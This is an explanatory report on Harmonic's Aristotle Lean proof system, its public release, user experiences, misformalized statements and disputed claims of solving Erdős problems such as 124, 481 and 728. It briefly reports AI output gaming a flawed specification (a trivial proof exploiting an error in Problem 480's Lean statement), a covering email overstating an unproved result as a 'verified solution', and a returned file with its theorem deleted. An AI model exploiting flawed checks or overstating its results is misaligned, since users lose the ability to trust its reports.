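# Harmonic's Aristotle after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: public release and use in research mathematics

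## What Aristotle does and how it reached the public

Aristotle is an artificial intelligence system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It was developed by Harmonic, a company in Palo Alto, California, founded in 2023 by Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, who also runs the brokerage Robinhood. Harmonic announced the system in July 2025 together with a gold-medal-level result on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Over the following months the company opened Aristotle to outside users, and some of them used it on questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind when he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom numbers and lists these questions on his Erdős Problems website. A problem counts as open there if the site has no known solution for it. The label is provisional, because for many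 of the problems nobody has searched the literature thoroughly.

### What Lean checks

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are both pieces of code. A small trusted program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. An author who has stated a theorem but not yet proved it puts the keyword `sorry` where the proof should go, and Lean accepts the file with a warning:

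```lean
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

Once a valid proof replaces the `sorry`, the warning goes away.

Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is called formalization, and Lean's kernel can't check whether the translation matches the intended meaning. If someone had mistakenly typed `Even (m + m)` in the last line of the statement, Lean would have accepted a proof of that too, although it is a much more trivial fact. A formal statement that differs from the intended one is called a misformalization, and a valid proof of it proves the wrong thing. The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124. When someone claims to have solved an Erdős problem in Lean, Lean can confirm only that the proof is correct. People still have to read the formal statement to check that it matches the intended problem, and search the literature to check that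 the result is new.

Aristotle produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, according to Harmonic's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025). Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, and that was the only formalization people did.

Aristotle has three parts. The first is a search program that takes a Lean file with gaps and tries to fill them step by step. A large language model (over 200 billion parameters in the Olympiad version) proposes each next step and estimates which branches look promising. The search can also try to prove the negation of a goal, so it sometimes disproves a statement. The second part, an informal reasoning system, drafts a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas (short intermediate results), translates their statements into Lean and passes them to the search. If the main theorem is still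 unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and tries again. The third part, Yuclid, is a separate solver for plane geometry that works outside Lean.

### From a phone app to open sign-up

Harmonic began releasing Aristotle on 28 July 2025 as a beta app for iPhones, with a waitlist. In its press release, Harmonic called the system "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free" (a hallucination is a falsehood that a language model states confidently). Achim repeated the claim in a TechCrunch interview quoted in TechBriefly's *This startup claims it has solved AI hallucination problem* (2025), saying that within the quantitative subjects Aristotle supports, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations". Users could scan a problem with the phone's camera and see the solution beside its Lean code, according to The Decoder's *AI startup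 tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*.

Researchers had more use for the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to Aristotle. Harmonic opened sign-ups for it on 8 October 2025, and the thread *Sign Up for the Aristotle API!* (2025) appeared the same day on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. At this stage the API only completed the sorries in a user's project. Within hours, Chris Hughes reported that it had proved that the n-dimensional simplex whose corners are the origin and the n unit vectors has volume 1/n!, which he had tried and failed to prove himself.

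Yury Kudryashov (2025), writing as both a Harmonic employee and a Mathlib maintainer, invited users in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API* to try Aristotle on unfinished Mathlib contributions, their own projects or small experiments. Harmonic sent access keys in batches and had worked through about a third of the sign-ups a week after the announcement. It stored every query. The original terms of use barred users from developing any competing product, apparently forever. Harmonic rewrote the terms on 23 October after Eric Wieser objected on the forum.

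The "informal" mode arrived in the third week of November. It takes English or LaTeX (the typesetting language mathematicians write in) and produces both the Lean statement and the proof. Boris Alexeev, who was using Aristotle on Erdős problems, wrote in the same thread that the mode arrived around 20 November. In a press release of 25 November, Harmonic dated plain-English input and automatic lemma generation to the week before. It also announced $120 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Harmonic was by then describing Aristotle as available to the public, but the waitlist lasted into the new year. On 10 January, Sharpe (2026), in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, passed on the company's notice that anyone could now sign up and start immediately.

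Aristotle was free to use in this period. In mid-January 2026, Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* described the API as a free beta and said Harmonic had not yet decided how or when to charge. In March, Harmonic added Aristotle Agent, a version that takes problems in plain English and works on them unaided for up to 24 hours. The news report *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev touts autonomous mathematician as Harmonic unveils Aristotle Agent* noted that Tenev advertised it as free "for now".

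### One request from start to finish

Kelly Davis, an early user, tested the informal mode with a one-sentence request to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In the older mode, a user would send a Lean file like the one above, with the `sorry` in place. In both modes, the user submits the file from a terminal or a script. The client program uploads it and any files it imports, except Mathlib and a few standard packages that Harmonic's server already holds. The server runs one fixed version of Lean, which regularly caused trouble for people whose projects had moved to newer ones. In February 2026, Aristotle was on version 4.24 while a project on the prime number theorem was on a pre-release of 4.28. Monticone (2026) published a workflow for getting around the mismatch in *How I use Aristotle*.

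Users in Kudryashov's thread reported waiting about 20 minutes for a few sorries and a day and a half for a long argument in LaTeX, though part of any wait could be time in the queue. Users can switch off their computers while they wait, because Harmonic runs the job remotely and emails them when the result is ready. A progress bar shows the percentage completed, but this is a rough estimate and sometimes goes down.

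If the run succeeds, Aristotle returns the file with a proof in place of each `sorry`, often with extra lemmas. A header lists the versions of Lean and Mathlib so the user can rerun the check locally. If the run fails, the `sorry` stays and a comment records that Aristotle failed to find a proof. The covering email can overstate the result. Nick Adfor received one announcing a "verified solution", but the attachment held two lemmas, both unproved. When a request uses up its computing budget, the header includes a notice of this and instructions to resubmit the same prompt with the partial file attached. Resubmitting did not always help. Paul Chavez got 822 lines of Lean from one of his papers, but when he sent them back with the original request, the system started over from scratch.

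Aristotle found a counterexample to one of Adfor's lemmas, which concerned polynomials whose coefficients are whole numbers modulo a prime. According to the lemma, if a monomial has a nonzero coefficient in the product of a polynomial h and m copies of another polynomial S, that coefficient stays nonzero after a constant is subtracted from each copy of S. Aristotle's output negated the statement, using the prime 2, a single copy of S, the variable x₀ for h, and the constant 1 both for S and for the number to subtract. The original product is then x₀, with coefficient 1, and the altered product is zero. The lemma was false as written because it lacked a hypothesis. Adfor had named S "sumX", and elsewhere in his file it stood for the sum of the variables, but the lemma did not require that. Another run on the same lemma returned only the notice of failure, so that notice is no evidence about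 whether a statement is true.

Harmonic had seen the same behaviour during training. *Aristotle* reports that the system found four false exercises in a few chapters of the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook and gave explicit counterexamples.

### What early users reported

Malcolm Sharpe, who described himself as not very experienced with Lean, found that Aristotle filled in sorries faster than he did, but he did not like the look of its proofs. His example was the continuity of the entropy function, a sum of terms of the form −p log p. Aristotle's five-line proof used `fun_prop`, a standard automatic tactic, to show that each term is continuous, then showed that their sum is, and then matched the result to the definition. Sharpe's own proof just unfolded the definition and called `fun_prop` on the whole sum. Achim, who had asked what could be better, agreed that the shorter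 proof was an improvement. Sharpe suggested that Aristotle try deleting parts of its finished proofs. Harmonic's technical report describes a clean-up stage that condenses proofs in much this way, so either the public service skipped that stage or the stage missed an easy case.

A proof's length matters more to people who have to read or maintain it than to those who only want to know whether the theorem is true. Kudryashov had warned in October that anyone contributing Aristotle's code to Mathlib should expect to clean it up and should understand it, since reviewers would question the contributor. Kim Morrison complained that the proofs were "merely true" and later wrote a script to tidy the output.

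Other complaints in the January thread were about running the service. A user posting as Bbbbbbbbba wanted to know during the wait whether the system was having trouble with the definitions, fixing a gap in the argument or just working through sorries, but could not tell. Matthew Ho repeatedly got a message that Aristotle had taken "a wrong turn". Kudryashov explained that this meant an internal error and that the developers had been notified, and he advised waiting a few days if it recurred after a retry. Vasily Ilin and Sidharth Hariharan lost their connections, Hariharan in one case after four hours. Vikram Shanker of Harmonic apologised on 23 January, blamed network instability, possibly on the company's side, and said the output was still available in the request history. Hariharan found that his runs had continued after the disconnection and filled in many of the sorries.

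The oddest report came from Timothy Chow on 15 January. He had sent a conjecture of his own with one `sorry`, asking for the case n = 0. The file came back with the `sorry`, the theorem and a couple of definitions removed. This would be a serious failure if it were common, because a file with its theorem deleted passes any check that only looks for remaining sorries. Four days later Chow wrote that he had tried again and it had worked. His best guess was that he had submitted the wrong version the first time. Nobody else in the thread described a deleted theorem, and the incident is weak evidence of a fault in Aristotle.

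### Testing the claim of no hallucinations

Harmonic's claim is close to right for the proof itself. If Lean accepts a file with no `sorry` and no unsound axiom, the theorem follows from its hypotheses, however unusual the proof. But some of Aristotle's output uses `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the guarantee then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Lawrence Wu of Harmonic says users often ask for `native_decide` to be replaced.

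The statement being proved may still be flawed. In the sorry-filling mode, the user writes the statement, and if its assumptions contradict each other, Aristotle could use the contradiction to prove anything. Kudryashov therefore advised being suspicious of any very short proof of a hard problem. In the informal mode, Aristotle also writes the statement, and users found it proving things they had not asked for.

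The mathematician Siddhartha Gadgil wanted a version of the Newton–Kantorovich theorem, which says roughly that a function very close to zero at some point, and well behaved around it, has an exact zero nearby. He had ChatGPT write a proof and gave it to Aristotle. The result compiled, but it included an extra hypothesis that the derivative has a left inverse. This limited the theorem to spaces of equal dimension and made it useless for his purpose. Alex Best of Harmonic correctly replied that the mistake was ChatGPT's. It had confused left and right inverses, and its English proof held only for equal dimensions unless someone did more work. Aristotle had made this hidden assumption explicit, which is a good argument for formalization. But the theorem it proved was still not the one Gadgil wanted, and he found out only because he asked ChatGPT to compare the statements and then checked the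 answer himself. Best said Harmonic would try to make such additions clearer. A later run dropped the extra hypothesis and proved that Newton's method converges, but did not state that a zero exists.

Aristotle mistranslated a lemma by Yoh Tanimoto even though his source proof was not faulty. The lemma held "for sufficiently large M", meaning for every M beyond some threshold, but Aristotle wrote "there exists M", which a single value would satisfy. Tanimoto corrected the Lean statement by hand, and Aristotle twice failed to prove it. He got the right statement and a proof only after he spelled out the threshold in his LaTeX. Chen Ling, by contrast, submitted a wrong formalization of a result about Schur numbers, and Aristotle explained the mistake, corrected the statement and proved it.

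*Aristotle* reports that the system's translations of its own lemmas typically contain errors. These errors do little harm, because a badly translated lemma either fails or is useless, and Lean still checks the main theorem as written. There is no similar safeguard when the main theorem is itself a machine translation. Harmonic's staff wrote the formal statements of the problems for the Olympiad, so the company's best evidence for "hallucination-free" came from a setting where this kind of error could hardly arise.

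### From mathematics to code

Harmonic's post on the technical report, *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, already listed code generation that needs no human verification among the system's uses. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025), published on 3 December 2025, announced the system's result on VERINA, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta. Harmonic used the part of the benchmark that supplies a short program and a formal specification and requires a proof that the program meets the specification.

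Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 specifications and disproved 23. The headline figure counts both, which is fair because "false" is the correct answer to a false claim. Proofs alone come to 84.7%, and the refutations mean that about an eighth of the entries had a bug in the program or the specification. One was a function that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle refuted it with the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 and k = 2, where 4 and 1 tie, and Harmonic traced the fault to the way the specification orders ties. The company compared Aristotle's score with those of language models tested when the benchmark came out, which were weaker than the models of December 2025. It tested the same version of Aristotle that the public could use through the API.

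*Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story carried by KSL on 27 October 2026, reported that Aristotle could now verify software in C and chip designs in Verilog, with usage-based pricing. According to Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, a conventional compiler that uses no AI translates the customer's code into Lean. The customer either writes the properties to check as assertions in the code or describes them in English, in which case Aristotle writes the theorem. Each property comes back proved, refuted with a counterexample that the customer can run, or unresolved. Although no language model translates the code, a property described in English carries the same risk that Gadgil and Tanimoto ran into.

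Other companies are also working in this market. Five days before the Reuters story, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists two start-ups with similar plans for Lean.

Mathematicians can probably still use Aristotle as they did in early 2026, but it may no longer be free. The product page offers verification of C and Verilog and mentions no service for mathematics. However, its sign-up button leads to the same Aristotle site where mathematicians registered in January, and Reuters described the move as an expansion from mathematical proofs. The only pricing on the page is "Pay for what you use", with separate arrangements for large companies and no free tier for research.

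## Problem 124 and the first claims to have solved open problems

In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev left Aristotle running overnight on a batch of Erdős problems he had picked by hand. He gave it only the formal statement of each problem, and by the time he woke up it had proved Problem 124. Vlad Tenev announced on X that Aristotle had settled a question open for nearly 30 years, and mathematicians spent the following days working out which question it had settled. The proof is short enough to give in full, which makes the dispute easier to follow.

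### The theorem and its proof

In Alexeev's Lean statement, the bases d₁, …, dₖ are whole numbers, each at least 2. If the numbers 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1, then every natural number is a sum a₁ + … + aₖ in which aᵢ has only the digits 0 and 1 in base dᵢ. The version on Bloom's site is slightly weaker because it requires different bases, all at least 3, and covers only sufficiently large numbers. Alexeev called his statement "a strengthening" of that version in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

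A number has only the digits 0 and 1 in base d exactly when it is a sum of distinct powers of d. For example, 10 is 9 + 1, which is written 101 in base 3. So the theorem can be restated in terms of a pool containing every power of every base, including a separate copy of 1 for each base. Every natural number should be a sum of members of this pool, with each member used at most once.

Brown's criterion, from a 1961 note in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, gives a simple test for this. Papers on such sequences still cite the note, including *Deletion thresholds and exponential examples for complete sequences* (2026). If the pool is arranged in increasing order and each term is at most 1 plus the sum of all the terms before it, every natural number is a sum of terms from the pool. If the terms so far produce every total from 0 to S, a new term v also produces every total from v to S + v,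 and because v is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges.

It remains to check that the powers pass the test. Let v be the next power in the list. For a base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, and they add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the first power of d not yet listed. Since v is the smallest power left, D is at least v, so these powers add up to at least (v − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the total is at least v − 1 times the sum of the 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1 by hypothesis, so the total is at least v − 1. Therefore v is at most 1 plus the sum of the powers before it, which completes the proof.

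The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just meet the hypothesis, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their list begins as follows.

| Next power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + sum of earlier powers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 27 | 43 | 70 |

The largest power that fits in 60 is 49, which leaves 11. The largest that fits in 11 is 9, which leaves 2, and two of the 1s make up the rest. Grouped by base, 60 = (9 + 1) + 1 + 49, which is 101 in base 3 plus 1 in base 4 plus 100 in base 7.

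Nobody disputed that the theorem is true. In *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, cameronfreer gives a second Lean proof, written with the help of general-purpose language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5. It is about 1,100 lines long and depends only on Lean's standard axioms, so it doesn't use the compiler shortcut that weakens some of Aristotle's output.

### The harder problem of 1996

Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, had asked about a smaller pool, containing only the powers of each base d from dᵏ upwards, for a fixed whole number k of at least 1. They conjectured that every sufficiently large number is still a sum of distinct members of the pool if the bases have no common factor and the 1/(dᵢ − 1) again add up to at least 1. They proved this for the bases 3, 4 and 7.

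The important difference is that the number 1 is no longer available. With k = 1, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection from it adds up to 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Brown's criterion fails at the first term. Gaps among the small numbers can then recur among larger ones as each new power joins the list, and the conjecture is that they eventually stop. The condition about common factors is also new. It isn't needed when 1 is available, but without 1, a set of even bases can produce only even sums.

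Erdős, writing alone, asked the question again in two collections of problems in 1997. According to *Problem #124*, a January 2026 copy of the site's entry, he did not mention common factors, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow the number 1 as a power. If he did, he was asking for the theorem that Aristotle proved. Otherwise his statement is false, because the bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy his condition on the sum, but all their powers from the first upwards are even and cannot add up to an odd number.

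The condition on the sum is necessary in both versions. The 1996 paper credits this observation to Carl Pomerance but gives no details. One argument uses the fact that there are arbitrarily large numbers N for which every base has a power equal to N or just above it. The powers below N add up to roughly N times the sum of the 1/(dᵢ − 1), so if that sum is less than 1, they can't add up to N − 1.

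The 1996 conjecture, the harder of the two versions, appears to be still open as of November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* is a page of Formal Conjectures, the company's public collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean. In May 2026 it listed the two versions separately, crediting the proof of the easier one to Alexeev using Aristotle and giving the other as a conjecture.

### The argument over novelty

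Tenev's announcement mistakenly traced the problem to the 1996 paper; the version Aristotle solved came from the 1997 collections. He added that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute". Mindplex called Alexeev a Harmonic mathematician, but Alexeev's own account of the work does not describe him that way.

Bloom's first response, on the problem's forum page, was surprise, because he thought the 1996 paper would surely have included so simple an argument if it worked. Normally this would have made him suspect a hidden mistake in the proof. But he couldn't see one and Lean had accepted the proof, so he looked at the problem's statement instead and identified the missing 1 and the common-factor condition as the likely source of the real difficulty. The case shows how formal verification helps a referee, since Bloom could skip the usual search for an error and go straight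 to examining the theorem's statement.

Bloom set out a fuller assessment on 30 November, first on X and then in the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved something Erdős asked in at least one source. He also thought the proof was at the level of a mathematical competition, where AI was already doing well, and pointed to a short description in ordinary language by a forum user called tsaf so that others could judge for themselves. The proof did not help with the harder version. Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem in the 30 years it had been open, and said he had just copied it onto the site and moved on.

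Most of this is well supported. The proof above needs one old lemma and a geometric series, and a strong competition student could find it if told that a short solution exists. The claim about effort is harder to establish. One mathematician on the forum remembered thinking about the problem briefly without spotting the connection, so it had received at least a little attention. It is also unclear why the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy version. Bloom took the omission as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked the argument, but he also said Erdős may have known it and miswritten the problem in 1997.

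Bloom's suggestion that the problem might already have appeared in a competition, and so in Aristotle's training data, is much more speculative, and he did not name a competition. In the same thread, TongKe Xue asked whether anyone could measure how close the proof was to the most similar material in the training data. Outsiders cannot measure this because AI companies keep that data private.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, had asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement was right, and for someone to check that the solution was not already in the literature. If both checks succeeded, he wrote, this would be "a very rare event". Bloom gave the statement a qualified yes, because it matched a question Erdős had asked but possibly not the one Erdős had in mind. Nobody in the discussion produced an earlier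 proof of the easy version. It follows from a criterion published in 1961, but apparently no one had written down the connection.

Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, placed the result among problems that are "unexpectedly easy to resolve" because of a technical flaw in their description. In his account, quoted by the mathematical physicist John Baez (2025), Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made it a consequence of Brown's criterion. The problem becomes easy when the restriction to powers above 1 is left out. Leaving out the common-factor condition does not make it easier, since that only widens the range of bases to cover.

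Alexeev did not contest much of this. He found the proof simple but beautiful, and agreed that it was olympiad-style. He said Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem, not "the" version. He also supported Bloom's plan to reword the entry and keep the 1996 question open.

An easy solution can still be useful to the people who maintain the list. Bloom started the site partly in the hope that modern mathematics "could clear up many of these more obscure problems", as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported, leaving a core of interesting and difficult ones. Aristotle cleared up 124, whose easy and hard versions had been confused for decades. But calling 124 an "Erdős problem" doesn't establish how difficult it was. When the research group Epoch AI wanted a benchmark of hard Erdős problems in August 2026, it asked Bloom to choose problems both difficult and mathematically significant. He selected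 68, about a tenth of those still unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*.

### Harmonic's claim of "multiple" solutions

Harmonic was claiming new mathematical results before the run on Problem 124. Its funding statement of 25 November, *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*, said that researchers were already using Aristotle "to prove open conjectures", but it did not name any. In December, the company's news page credited a beta version of Aristotle with solving "multiple open Erdos problems, which had been unsolved for decades". Baez quoted that sentence and matched it to Problems 124, 481 and 480.

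Problem 481 starts with a list containing only the number 1 and a fixed set of rules, each of which multiplies a number by some positive integer aᵢ and adds another, bᵢ. Applying every rule to every number in the current list gives the next list. The task is to show that if the 1/aᵢ add up to more than 1, some list contains the same number twice. Erdős and his collaborator Ronald Graham wrote that it was surprising the problem "offers difficulty".

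For the rules 2x + 1, 2x + 2 and 2x + 3, the sum is 3/2. The first list is 1, the second is 3, 4, 5, and the third is 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, which repeats 9 and 11. A repeat was inevitable because each step triples the number of entries while the largest entry only about doubles. After four steps there are 81 entries, none larger than 61. If the multipliers differ, one can group the entries by how many times each rule was used to make them, and after enough steps the same kind of count forces a repeat within one of the groups.

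Kevin Barreto, a contributor to the site, posted a proof in the comments, and Aristotle found one of its own. David Klarner turned out to have solved the problem in 1982, by essentially the same argument as Barreto's. Aristotle's proof was correct and proved the intended statement, but the result was not new, which is the kind of case Buzzard's second check is meant to catch.

Problem 480 concerns how close together some terms of an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 must come. According to Baez, the formal statement in Lean contained an error that Aristotle exploited to find a trivial proof. That proof does not address the original problem.

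Of the three problems, only 124 was plausibly both unsolved and a question Erdős had asked, and Aristotle settled the easier reading of it. Justifying the word "multiple" would take at least one more case of that quality. Bloom wrote on 2 December that 124 and 481 were "definitely on the easy end" and that AI could not yet say anything new about almost all the other Erdős problems. He expected that people were already trying many of them, at a few hours per run.

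There was also confusion about who deserved credit. On 7 December, Baez criticized a Business Insider article about Axiom Math, another start-up building an AI mathematician. The article reported Axiom's claim to have solved two Erdős problems "that eluded mathematicians for decades". Baez identified them as 124 and 481, and objected that the first was a misstated, easier version and that Klarner had already solved the second. But he assumed that Axiom's program had solved them first. After the head of Axiom explained what had happened, Baez published a correction saying that Harmonic had been the first to use AI on these problems and that Axiom had perhaps redone the proofs. He admitted he should have checked before drawing such dramatic conclusions. The correction did not affect his complaint about novelty, which applied whichever company had solved the problems.

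### Three kinds of misformalization

Alexeev distinguishes three kinds of misformalization, with Problems 480, 56 and 124 as examples. In 480, the Lean code did not match the English text. Anyone who reads Lean can find such a mistake by comparing the two line by line, and can fix it by correcting the file.

Problem 56 leaves out a condition that a mathematician would assume. It asks for the largest set of numbers between 1 and N that does not contain k + 1 members, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The conjectured answer is the set of all multiples of the first k primes in that range. This fails when N = 2 and k = 2. The first two primes are 2 and 3, so the conjectured set is {2}, but {1, 2} is larger and also qualifies because it has fewer than three members. The conjecture makes sense only if N is at least as large as the k-th prime. Without that condition, a prover can refute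 the statement with a tiny example, which is of no mathematical interest but shows whoever wrote the statement what is missing. Disproving the real conjecture took much more work. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian did so in 1994 with a counterexample at k = 212.

A typo in the source text can have a similar effect. In January 2026, the formula in the site's entry for 124 had dᵣ, the largest base, where it should have had dᵢ. As printed, it requires r/(dᵣ − 1) to be at least 1, where r is the number of bases. But the bases are all different and at least 3, so the largest is at least r + 2. No set of bases can therefore meet the condition, and a Lean statement that copied the formula exactly would have been vacuously true. cameronfreer noticed the typo and formalized the correct inequality.

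The Lean statement of Problem 124 that Alexeev used agreed with a reasonable reading of what Erdős wrote in 1997, but the 1997 wording didn't match the problem Erdős and his co-authors had posed a year earlier. Comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 wording could not have revealed this mismatch. Someone had to go back to the papers, and it is still unclear from them what Erdős meant. Bloom has to choose the most sensible version of problems throughout the site because, as Quanta Magazine noted, Erdős often stated them ambiguously.

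In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers took all this as a reason to stop dividing problems cleanly into "solved" and "unsolved". He suggested running an AI on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a fixed date and publishing all the results, including the failures and the statements that turned out to be wrong. This would show how many attempts were behind each success, which announcements of single solutions leave out. He warned, however, that the collection leans heavily towards areas of mathematics whose definitions are already in Mathlib.

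## Problem 728: a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, produced the mathematical argument for Problem 728, and Aristotle translated it into Lean. Aristotle had worked alone on Problem 124. Two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, ran the Problem 728 project. Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had studied some mathematics at university but left before finishing.

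### A false start on Problem 333

In late 2025, Barreto and Price began giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from Bloom's site. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, an AI researcher then gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made no progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems look easier than they were.

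Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He believed that a language model had, for the first time, autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. On the Erdős site, "autonomously" means that the AI supplies the mathematical ideas, while people only choose the problem, write the prompts and relay feedback. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind according to Quanta Magazine, and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly.

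Aletheia, a research agent built by a team led by Google DeepMind, had already found that the solution to Problem 333 was in the literature. The team had run it on 700 open problems between 2 and 9 December, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, but was holding back the results until it had checked them all.

### What the problem asks

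Problem 728 comes from a 1975 paper by Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The question is how large the excess k = a + b − n can be.

The version on Bloom's site required a and b to be at least some small fraction of n, and k to be larger than a given multiple of log n (the natural logarithm). It set no upper limit on k, which makes the problem trivial. If a and b both equal n, then k is also n, and both sides of the divisibility are n!·n!. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the entry in Formal Conjectures, points out the flaw and requires k to lie between two multiples of log n.

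The theorem that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle eventually proved meets this requirement. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n such that

- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
- C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

In the theorem, a and b also both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any chosen ε between 0 and 1/2, which excludes the trivial solutions. The Formal Conjectures version requires only one triple for each choice of constants.

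### Two attempts in three days

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives the fullest history of the proof. Nat Sothanaphan is a software engineer and one of the most active users of the Erdős site's forum. On 4 January, Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* describes this first result as a proof of a tightened version of the problem. Forum users discussed what Erdős could have meant, agreed on a reading, and concluded that Barreto's result was only partial.

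The first argument had ignored the factor k! on the right-hand side, which limited what it could prove. Without k!, a!·b! has to divide n! itself. The exponent of 2 in n! is n minus the number of 1s in n's binary expansion, so k can be no larger than the total number of 1s in the binary expansions of a and b. That total is at most a fixed multiple of log n, as Erdős had observed in 1968, but the theorem has to hold for every multiple.

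On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle an arbitrarily large multiple. The model identified the discarded k! and repaired the proof. Aristotle produced a formal version on 6 January. Some people on the forum thought a human had pointed out the k!, which would have meant the solution was not autonomous. Barreto and Tao had both noticed it, but Barreto said he had not told the model. Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, and others on the forum came to accept it.

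### The proof

Sothanaphan's paper explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It begins by setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which leaves only m and k to choose. The condition becomes that (m + k)!·m! divides (2m)!·k!. Dividing both sides by m!·m!·k! gives the equivalent condition that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x.

For k = 2, the first few cases are easy to check by hand.

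| m | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(m + 2, 2) | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 | 45 |
| C(2m, m) | 20 | 70 | 252 | 924 | 3432 | 12870 |
| Divides? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The case m = 5 works because 252 = 12 × 21. It gives the triple a = 7, b = 5, n = 10, so 7!·5! divides 10!·2!.

For larger numbers, the proof proceeds one prime at a time. A number divides another exactly when no prime has a higher exponent in the first than in the second. By Kummer's nineteenth-century theorem, the exponent of a prime p in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p.

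Since 21 = 3 × 7, the case m = 5 needs at least one carry in base 3 and one in base 7. In base 3, 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 with two carries. In base 7, 5 + 5 = 13 with one carry. The case m = 4 needs a carry in base 3 because 15 is divisible by 3. But 4 is written 11 in base 3, and 11 + 11 = 22 with no carry, so 70 has no factor of 3 and 15 can't divide it. The case m = 7 fails because doubling 7 in base 3 gives only one carry, while 36 contains the factor 3 twice, since 7 + 2 = 9. The proof therefore has to find an m that gives many carries and is not closely followed by a number divisible by an unusually high prime power.

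C(m + k, k) is the product of the k numbers from m + 1 to m + k, divided by k!. If one number with the highest power of p is set aside, the others together have no more factors of p than k! does, so dividing by k! cancels all of theirs. It is then enough to check that the number of carries is at least the exponent of p in the number set aside.

This is always true for primes above 2k. Suppose pʲ divides m + i, where i is at most k. Then m is i short of a multiple of pʲ, so in base p its last digit is p − i and the j − 1 digits before that are all p − 1. Because i is less than p/2, each of these j digits is more than p/2 and produces a carry. In the example above, 7 divides 5 + 2, and the last digit of 5 in base 7 is 7 − 2.

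Primes up to 2k take more work. Let c be a constant between C₁ and C₂, let M be a large number, and let k be c log M rounded down. The goal is to find m between M and 2M. Each prime p in this range is tiny compared with m, so m has at least on the order of log M / log log M digits in base p. Any digit of at least p/2 forces a carry, and between a third and a half of the possible digits are that large, so a typical m has many carries. The highest exponent of p among the next k numbers is usually much smaller than the number of carries, at most on the order of log log M.

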